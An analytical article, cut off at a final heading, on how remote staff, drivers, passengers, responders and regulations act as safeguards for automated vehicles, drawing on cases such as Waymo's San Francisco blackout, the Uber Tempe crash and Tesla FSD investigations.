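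Waymo cautioned that not all of these stops happened because of dark signals. Some cars were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and the company cannot always determine whether a car needed help. This caveat is reasonable, and it means that 1,593 overstates the number of cars waiting for answers at dark junctions. But the 96 percent figure counts a car as resolved even if it blocked a junction for half an hour before driving away, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted and whether passengers were in the cars, but Waymo gave neither durations nor passenger numbers.

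The commission also asked how the stops had affected police, fire crews and other responders. Waymo declined to speculate about their experience, but knew of two cars that responders had moved by hand. That number would not include a crew that was delayed behind a car but didn't move it. More than two years earlier, the City and County of San Francisco had argued in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that growing interference from driverless cars would undermine already stretched emergency resources.

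Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes. The power cut might have disabled wireless communication, the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or the system for handling requests might have failed under the load. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the third. Smith added that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

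Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a line, answering a request from the car at the back doesn't help until the car at the front has moved. Smith argued that a company has to treat the cars as one system to clear a jam like this, and that answering each request separately may not be enough.

### How a short surge becomes a long wait

A backlog of requests can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 7.5 minutes for an answer.

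The delay also continues after the surge ends. If requests then drop to 20 a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. Ten more agents would have been just enough to keep up if requests had arrived evenly.

Stopped cars can add to the backlog by causing other cars to stop and request help. Suppose every 20 cars in the queue cause one extra request a minute. The backlog after 15 minutes would then be nearly 450, and a new request would wait about 11 minutes.

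The order in which agents answer also matters. If 60 of the 300 waiting cars are stopped in junctions, agents can clear those 60 in 1.5 minutes by answering them first. If agents answer in the order requests arrive, some of those cars may block a junction for another 7.5 minutes. The system should also drop requests that cars have already resolved, so agents don't spend time on them.

### When the answer is wrong

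The best-documented error by remote staff happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes for the US government. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

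The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings.

This failure differed from the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall a month earlier, in which the planner prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped. In Austin, the car correctly stopped and asked remote staff for help when it was unsure, but their answer led it to proceed when it should have stayed stopped.

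All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated images. An agent in Michigan seems less likely than one overseas to have had either problem.

Letting a car overrule remote staff gives the least protection on the questions where it most needs help, because it can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If a remote agent proposes a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the car's software is unsure whether a bus has its signals on and the car asks the agent, it has little basis for rejecting a confident "No".

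Waymo withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may correct carelessness, but the next agent could also misread an unclear image. For school buses, Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car sets off again, which would keep the car waiting behind the bus a few seconds longer. As an invented example, if each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000 times. Two people looking at the same poor video would make the same mistake more often than that.

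Remote staff can also make a car harder to free. techyes' *Waymo driverless stuck traffic roadside assistance video* recounts a 2021 case in which Waymo admitted that a remote specialist had given a stuck car incorrect guidance. A roadside crew had to complete the trip.

A remote agent can be useful after a collision if the car stays where it is. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica at up to 17 mph, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, the NTSB reported. The student had minor injuries. Koopman recommended roughly this sequence after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, although remote staff in that case had called the crash minor. However, Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" a person's confirmation that one occurred, and it mentioned no exception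 for someone who may be trapped underneath.

### The Wuhan stoppage

More staff would not help if they could not reach the cars, as may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police began receiving calls at 8.57 pm about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads. At least 100 cars had stopped, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) wrote that passengers could not get out for up to two hours.

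Police blamed a "system failure" for the outage, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message inside a car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. These accounts don't establish what failed, or whether the cars stopped because they had lost their connection.

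The failures in Wuhan and San Francisco may have exposed different weaknesses. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could still send requests, but too few people were free to answer. In Wuhan, remote staff may have been unable to send the cars any instructions, so people had to go to them.

US companies told Markey that their vehicles can cope with a lost connection. Waymo's cars should keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Nuro's come to a "safe state" automatically. This is reasonable for one car near a wide shoulder. But a car on an elevated road with no shoulder has to be able to reach the next exit without help, and a hundred cars that lose their connection at the same time will need the same stopping places.

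### Keeping the queue short

Since the blackout, Waymo has introduced a way to mark a region as having no power. This gives the cars context, so they send fewer requests to remote staff. In the queue example, halving the requests to 30 a minute would prevent the backlog without extra staff. But one wrong mark affects every car in the region. Some signals may have backup power, and others come back on before anyone removes the mark. The mark should therefore make cars readier to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it should not override a camera that detects a lit one. Marking regions this way also doesn't help in a kind of emergency that nobody prepared for.

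Waymo has also added an alarm that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service. At the invented rates above, 1,100 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, with a delay of more than 27 minutes. If an alarm led the company to act after five minutes, 100 cars would be waiting, with a delay of 2.5 minutes. An alarm based on the dark signals themselves could have given hours of warning, since the first signals failed at noon. But even after rides are suspended, cars on their way to a depot still have to cross the same junctions.

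A time limit would help the cars already in the queue. If no answer came within, say, a minute, the car would carry out an action chosen in advance. Aurora says its trucks would similarly pull off the freeway if a specialist did not respond. With a one-minute limit in the queue example, about a third of the cars would act without an answer, and the backlog would stop growing.

If remote staff don't answer within the time limit, the right action depends on the question. At a dark traffic light, the car could proceed as at a four-way stop, as human drivers must. If it may be beside a school bus, it should stay where it is. It should not wait on a rail crossing at all. If the car were always released when the limit expired, it would be allowed to pass school buses whenever staff were too busy to answer in time.

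Staffing ratios are simpler to enforce. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1246 required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. Waymo, with 3,000 cars, would have needed about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects that the ratio does not account for how often vehicles request help.

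That objection is a good one for ordinary days, when most of the 1,000 would have little to do, but it is weaker for a blackout. If 829 cars sent requests at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about six minutes to answer them all. With one agent for every three cars, it would take about a minute and a half. A regulator could instead set a maximum wait under a realistic surge and let companies choose between hiring staff and reducing requests.

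A later version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, included a requirement for enough communications capacity to support the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That capacity prevents a technical bottleneck, but it does not shorten the queue if there are too few agents to handle the sessions.

Companies can also keep the number of cars in line with the number of remote staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer cars available, call in more people or move requests to another centre if necessary. This works best when demand rises gradually, because a sudden power cut affects cars that are already on the road.

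Remote staff cannot tow a car or push it out of a junction. Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) pointed out that California law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, which could leave local emergency crews to deal with the car. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the bill has since become law and requires local support from 2028.

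### Where is remote driving acceptable?

Remote driving removes the problem of a car that cannot interpret or accept advice, but it makes the connection essential to safety. Brettin and colleagues note that companies currently choose where to drive remotely mainly by network quality. They consider this a poor basis because a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee, so they would permit remote driving only where the car could still stop adequately by itself.

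Low speed makes that condition easier to meet. If a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph takes half a second to detect a lost connection and then brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it stops in under six metres, compared with about 62 metres at 40 mph.

A speed limit alone is not enough, because a car that loses its connection on a rail crossing will stop within six metres and may still be on the rails. Before a remote driver takes a car over the crossing, the car needs a way to get clear of the rails on its own, or someone at the scene who can move it.

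## Can people in and around the car act as the safeguard?

Unlike remote staff, a person in or beside the car needs no data connection and can see smoke, a train or a police officer directly. But a driver has to be paying attention when the software fails, an officer has to be able to communicate an instruction to the software, and a robotaxi passenger may have no brake pedal. People also give bad instructions, so the car is sometimes right to refuse them.

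### Why supervision gets worse as automation improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the machine and handle whatever it cannot. People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they get too little practice to take over well when it does.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers did several simulated flying tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engine. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

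Drivers show a similar pattern on real roads. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent 20 people cars with driver assistance for four weeks. Drivers whose cars also kept themselves in the centre of the lane were more than twice as likely at the end as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

Better software can still make driving safer, but by less than the drop in errors suggests. In an invented example, a driver covers 12,000 miles a year. If the software needs correcting every 100 miles, the driver has 120 corrections to make a year and, being used to them, might miss 1 percent, or 1.2. If it needs correcting every 10,000 miles, the driver has only 1.2 corrections to make a year but, no longer expecting them, might miss 20 percent, or 0.24. In this example, a hundredfold drop in errors reduces missed corrections only fivefold.

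Cameras that check where a driver is looking address part of this problem, but they cannot detect whether the driver expects the car to deal with a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people on a test track supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an object in the lane. Twenty-one of them hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

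### How long does a takeover take?

A Level 3 system lets the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road, so they may be reading when a takeover request comes. They then have to notice the signal, look up, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a response and carry it out. Experiments often measure only the time until the person first moves the wheel or pedals.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and slower when holding a device such as a phone. They also responded faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, so the average is too low for a driver who has not had a request in months.

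Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers by letting 26 drivers in a motorway simulator take back control when they felt ready. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest took almost 26 seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in their simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking back control to steer steadily again.

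| What the time covers | Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average first response (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 s | 83 m |
| Median without urgency, nothing else to do (Eriksson and Stanton) | 4.6 s | 139 m |
| Median without urgency, reading (Eriksson and Stanton) | 6.1 s | 185 m |
| A ten-second warning | 10 s | 306 m |
| Slowest driver (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.8 s | 787 m |
| Steady steering (Merat and colleagues) | 35–40 s | 1,070–1,220 m |

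Drivers can respond quickly but make poor decisions. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

If a designer allows only the median takeover time, half of all drivers will have too little. Ten seconds is enough for many more of them, but the car then has to identify the problem 306 metres ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit or roadworks on its map. If its sensors detect debris at 100 metres, only 3.3 seconds remain, so the car has to brake or steer by itself, whatever the person does. Takeover requests are therefore of little use except for problems the car can predict.

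### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
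| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the software changes the label to "other" |
| 4.2 | The label changes back to "vehicle" |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other"; she is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It becomes "bicycle" again; the software recognises a hazard and starts a one-second delay |
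| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

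Uber had added the one-second delay because its software raised false alarms, and engineers did not want the car to brake hard for hazards that were not there. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to act. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

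That last condition is hard to defend, because a slower impact is much less likely to kill. The car was travelling at roughly 43 mph when it recognised the hazard, about 22 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 17 and 27 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took effect. Uber had reduced needless stops by relying on a person to brake when a stop was needed.

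The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone, spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the operator's failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier and rarely reviewed video of its operators at work.

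The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled while the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### Tesla's supervised driving software

Uber's operator was a paid employee on a test route. Tesla relies on its customers to do the same job with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that can also follow a route. In both of its investigations into FSD, NHTSA is examining whether drivers have a fair chance to intervene.

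#### Poor visibility

FSD relies on cameras alone, which glare, fog and dust can blind. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

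Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which NHTSA (2026) estimates now covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes that this stage typically precedes a potential recall. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) told Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the software or that they had to step in. It asked how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, FSD recognising it, the alert and the handover. It also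 asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

Those intervals matter more than the average takeover time. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over cannot use an alert that arrives one second before impact. Drivers can see fog without an alert, but not how badly it affects the cameras.

#### Rail crossings and red lights

The other investigation began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some cars stopped completely at a red light, then drove on while it was still red. The agency is examining whether such sudden moves "forestall the driver's supervision", and has extended the investigation to rail crossings.

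NHTSA had already raised the failures of Tesla's FSD at rail crossings with the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Two senators had also urged a formal investigation in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025). NBC News found more than 40 reports of such failures on social media, according to Electrek (2026). In one case in Pennsylvania, a Tesla drove onto the tracks and a train hit it after everyone had got out.

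The reports continued in 2026. Joshua Brown, a Texas owner who had driven more than 40,000 miles with the software, told the news agency Storyful that his car stopped for a lowered crossing arm, then drove through it as a train approached. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026) reports that he pressed the accelerator to get clear. In August, the journalist Lei Xing braked to keep a Tesla off an active crossing. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the car was running Tesla's newest release and approached at 9 mph with the lights flashing.

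A stop line in the United States may be only 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the nearest rail. At 9 mph a car covers four metres a second, so a driver who has settled in to wait for the train has little more than a second to stop the car before it reaches the rail. Brown and Xing both managed to intervene, but in opposite ways, and each driver's response could have been fatal in the other's position.

Owners' accounts and videos cannot show how often FSD fails at crossings, because nobody has counted the crossings it handled correctly. The software also did not necessarily cause the fatal crashes that happened while it was on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point to redacted federal records that limit what the public can learn about these crashes. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome in either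 investigation.

### Police, firefighters and road crews

A police officer directing traffic by hand can overrule the lights, the signs and the map. To obey, a driverless car has to detect the officer, track their arm movements, and classify the gesture as "stop", "go" or something else. Waymo said in a 2022 blog post that its software estimates the position of points on the body, such as elbows and wrists, to help interpret gestures. The car also has to work out whether the signal is meant for it or for the next lane, and whether the person signaling has the authority to direct traffic.

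Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026 over a fault of this kind, which Rivers describes as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer who was then "temporarily obstructed". Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. The press accounts do not explain what the car hit or what hid the officer.

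The car probably treated the order to stop as lasting only while the officer was in view. When a passing bus blocks a human driver's view of an officer, the driver assumes the officer is still there. In two earlier crashes, the software also had the information it needed but stopped using it, which contributed to each crash. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's past positions when it relabelled her, and Cruise's lost track of the woman under its car.

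If an officer orders the car to stop, it could wait until it sees a new signal, but it would then wait indefinitely if the officer walked away. A better rule would keep the car stopped while anything blocks its view of where the officer was. Once it can see that the officer has gone, it could ask remote staff what to do or go back to obeying the traffic light.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises a harder case, in which someone who is not a police officer waves a car through a red light. Stopping for an impostor only loses the car some time, but driving through a red light for one may mean hitting someone. A sensibly designed car would therefore stop for almost anybody but require much stronger evidence, such as a uniform and a position in the middle of the junction, before disobeying a traffic light. Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it onto a freeway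 where it is not allowed to drive. It might have to decline the order and wait for someone to move it.

#### Moving the car by hand

Responders sometimes need to stop or move a car that fails to follow their directions. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it as it approached their hoses. The officer who cleared the way for the ambulance in Austin in 2026 got in and drove the car. This was faster and safer than breaking a window, but it required an unlocked door, a steering wheel and software that allowed manual control.

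Any method simple enough for a firefighter to use in a hurry may also suit a thief. If the company has to unlock the controls over the phone, the car is more secure, but responders have to wait for an answer, likely on a day when many others are calling. A control that only stops the car and keeps it still would be less useful to a thief, and it would have been enough to protect the hoses, but it would not have let the ambulance through.

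Tesla's Cybercab makes this more difficult because it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, as NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. An officer cannot drive one away as the officer in Austin did, so Tesla has to offer another way to move the car, such as a remote command or a plug-in control.

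### What can a passenger do?

A robotaxi passenger can usually press a button, on a screen or in an app, to request that the car pull over, and can also call support staff. The button ends the trip early, but the software still chooses where to stop and steers and brakes on the way there.

Pulling over at the nearest free kerb helps a passenger who feels ill but may not help one who sees a flood. Suppose the car is travelling at 40 mph, the water is 100 metres ahead and the nearest free kerb is 300 metres ahead. The car would reach the water in under six seconds if it headed for the kerb, but it would stop in about 53 metres if it braked in its lane. A button for an immediate stop would therefore protect passengers from hazards the software has missed, but pressing it in a tunnel or a fast lane would create a new hazard. In a tunnel, the car could reduce that risk by continuing slowly to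 the exit while showing the passenger that it has received the request.

Neither button can make the car go. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car didn't move because they were in its way. Refusing to drive towards people is right in nearly every case, but here it let the men hold her there. She could call for help but couldn't drive off, as she might have in her own car.

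A button also doesn't help much when the whole system fails. During the Wuhan stoppage, the cars had already stopped and passengers needed a way out. Doors that open from the inside without power or a network connection are essential, although passengers on an elevated road may be safer staying in the car.

Passengers are also a weak safeguard because nobody asks them to watch the road, and they may be children, asleep or drunk. An operator can benefit from a passenger's warning but cannot rely on getting one.

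### When should a machine overrule a person?

Many ordinary cars already act against what the driver is doing. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers and US government bodies, reported in 2025 that 2021 to 2023 models with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 52 percent less often than comparable cars without it. The reduction for 2015 to 2017 models was 46 percent.

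It does less for pedestrians, reducing frontal crashes with them by 9 percent in the same study. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found a larger reduction, 27 percent, in 2022, but none on dark roads without street lights, where many pedestrians die.

AEB can also brake suddenly when there is no obstacle ahead. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of this, or about one for every 6,200 cars, though most drivers who experience a false activation probably never report it. A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could trigger emergency braking by mistake.

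The choice to intervene depends on more than the chance that the danger is real. Let *q* be that chance, and *r* the chance that the person will deal with the danger in time. If a crash does harm *L* and a needless intervention does harm *F*, the machine should act when

*q*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*F*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 1,000 and *F* is 50. Three seconds before a possible collision, *q* might be 10 percent and *r* 95 percent, because most drivers will brake by themselves. The left side is then 5 and the right side 45, so the car should wait. With one second left, *q* might be 80 percent and *r* 20 percent. The left side is then 640 and the right side 10, so the car should brake.

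Waiting makes sense if the operator might act during the wait and the car's intervention will still work afterwards. Uber's one-second delay met neither condition, because the operator was not going to act and the car did not brake hard when the delay ended.

#### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The US Air Force has used an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

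Its designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second was that it not impede the pilot, and their third was that it prevent collisions. Pilots had learned to ignore or switch off earlier warning systems that gave too many false alarms, so this one acts at the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. Pilots can also override it.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System used in fighter jets has saved more than ten pilots, according to its developers. In 2016 a student over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of a steep dive while the instructor shouted over the radio. In such a case the pilot will almost certainly not act, and the system does not override anyone's judgement.

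A road car has a harder task than an aircraft avoiding mountains, because the objects it has to avoid keep moving, while mountains are fixed and mapped. Braking needlessly is also more dangerous than pulling up needlessly, because the car has traffic behind it and the aircraft is usually in empty sky.

### Who should have the last word?

The argument for people is strongest when the machine's information is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a faulty sensor led automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could see or feel that something was badly wrong, but they did not manage to stop the software. Similarly, a driver can smell smoke, and an officer can know about a closure that no map shows. If people cannot overrule the software, nobody on the spot can correct an error that its designers did not foresee.

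However, people may not be paying attention or have time to act. Uber's operator had full authority over the car but did not use it until a fiftieth of a second before the impact. People can also cause harm by overriding the system. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla continued past the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed someone inside. FSD had been on, but preliminary data in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) indicate that the driver overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB has not determined why the driver pressed the accelerator.

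Always letting the person overrule the machine, or the machine overrule the person, would lead to the wrong decision in some of these cases. In most places, either should be able to stop the car, because a needless stop on a quiet street does little harm. Overruling the other's decision to stop should require more evidence, as when someone waves a car through a red light. The exception is where stopping is dangerous. A car on a rail crossing, for example, should clear the rails before it obeys a passenger's request to pull over.

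The accelerator is the hardest control to write a rule for. Software could have ignored the pedal in Katy, where a house stood ahead, and some cars already cut power when the driver presses the accelerator hard with an obstacle in front. But Brown also accelerated hard, and by his account that saved him from the train. If there had also been a lowered arm on the far side of the tracks, software that blocked acceleration towards obstacles would have kept him on the rails. The software would have to distinguish a thin barrier that is worth breaking from a house that is not, which again depends on how well the car identifies what is in front of it.

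## What do laws and standards require?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lets an automated system reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as accelerating towards a house, as happened in Katy. The regulation covers only systems that do the driving while a person stands ready to take over, so it would not have applied to the Tesla in Katy, which was running driver assistance.

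### Which rules are in force?

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two broader sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADSs). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect within about a month, but the formal process takes longer.

The first, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before late January 2027. It would be blocked only if more than a fifth of them objected. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a model for national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory decides through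 its own process whether to adopt all or part of it.

The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is only partly in force. The Act's permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the scheme for authorising self-driving vehicles to follow in the second half of 2027.

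China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, China relies on a recommended standard from 2024, conditional approvals for particular models, and local rules in cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen.

### Staying within the ODD

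The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires an automated driving system (ADS) to recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), anticipate leaving it, and stop the vehicle when it reaches the boundary. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type. Standing water is not on that list, although a manufacturer could add it. A working draft from the European Commission (2021) mentioned the maximum depth of water in which a vehicle may operate.

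The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), which is a weakness. If a company restricts its cars in heavy rain but sets no limit for floodwater, a car that enters a flood on a dry afternoon has not clearly left its ODD. The UK Act gives the government more say, because each authorisation must specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle may drive itself.

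Regulation 157 sets part of the ODD by law. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue a takeover request early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. It therefore has to issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down during the wait.

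Strict limits can also cause needless stops. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, a self-parking car may carry on if a positioning error makes it appear to have left its ODD but it then confirms that it is still inside. The same amendment prepares the way for unlimited sales of self-parking cars. Other fully automated vehicles remain under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

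### Reaching a minimal risk condition

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, Regulation 157 requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder.

A car travelling at 60 km/h that detects floodwater 100 metres ahead will reach it in six seconds, before the ten seconds are over. The regulation allows the car to stop before it reaches the water, because the system must also be able to stop for a blocked lane. This requirement helps only if the software classifies the water as a blockage.

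The car must stop where it achieves "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which may be in its own lane. The EU regulation sets the same braking target and requires the car to stop in the "safest possible place". Both tests depend on the options available, so they are open to Smith's objection that any system able to stop could pass. Regulation 157 partly addresses this objection by requiring systems that drive faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

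The EU regulation is less clear about what the ADS must do after a crash. The ADS must aim both to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A designer could read that as an instruction to pull over after every collision, as the Cruise robotaxi did with a woman underneath it. Another provision gives the highest priority to protecting human life, which should rule out moving the car with a person under it, but the section on crashes does not mention that situation.

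The new UN rules are less strict about where a vehicle stops. According to proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they set out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it ends up. SAE International noted that manufacturers must therefore report when a vehicle fails to reach that condition, but not when it does so in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). On that reading, this category of report would not have to include a car that reached the condition by stopping on a rail crossing.

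### Responding to people

Under Regulation 157, the driver overrides the system by braking harder than it does. The accelerator may also override the system, unless the manufacturer decides otherwise. The system must monitor whether the driver is available. If it cannot confirm this, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it must issue a takeover request.

A fully automated vehicle may have no driver, so the EU regulation covers passengers and people outside the vehicle. Passengers must be able to request a stop and to get out of a stationary vehicle in an emergency. The automated driving system (ADS) must interact safely with police officers, road workers and emergency crews, but the regulation does not specify which gestures the system must recognize or what it should do if two people give conflicting instructions.

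The UK Act requires a vehicle that issues a takeover request to give the person enough time to take control, and to deal safely with a person who does not respond. China's standard requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is ready. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, manufacturers must also explain a system's limits in the owner's manual and through dashboards, websites and other channels.

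### How US law turns a failure to stop into a recall

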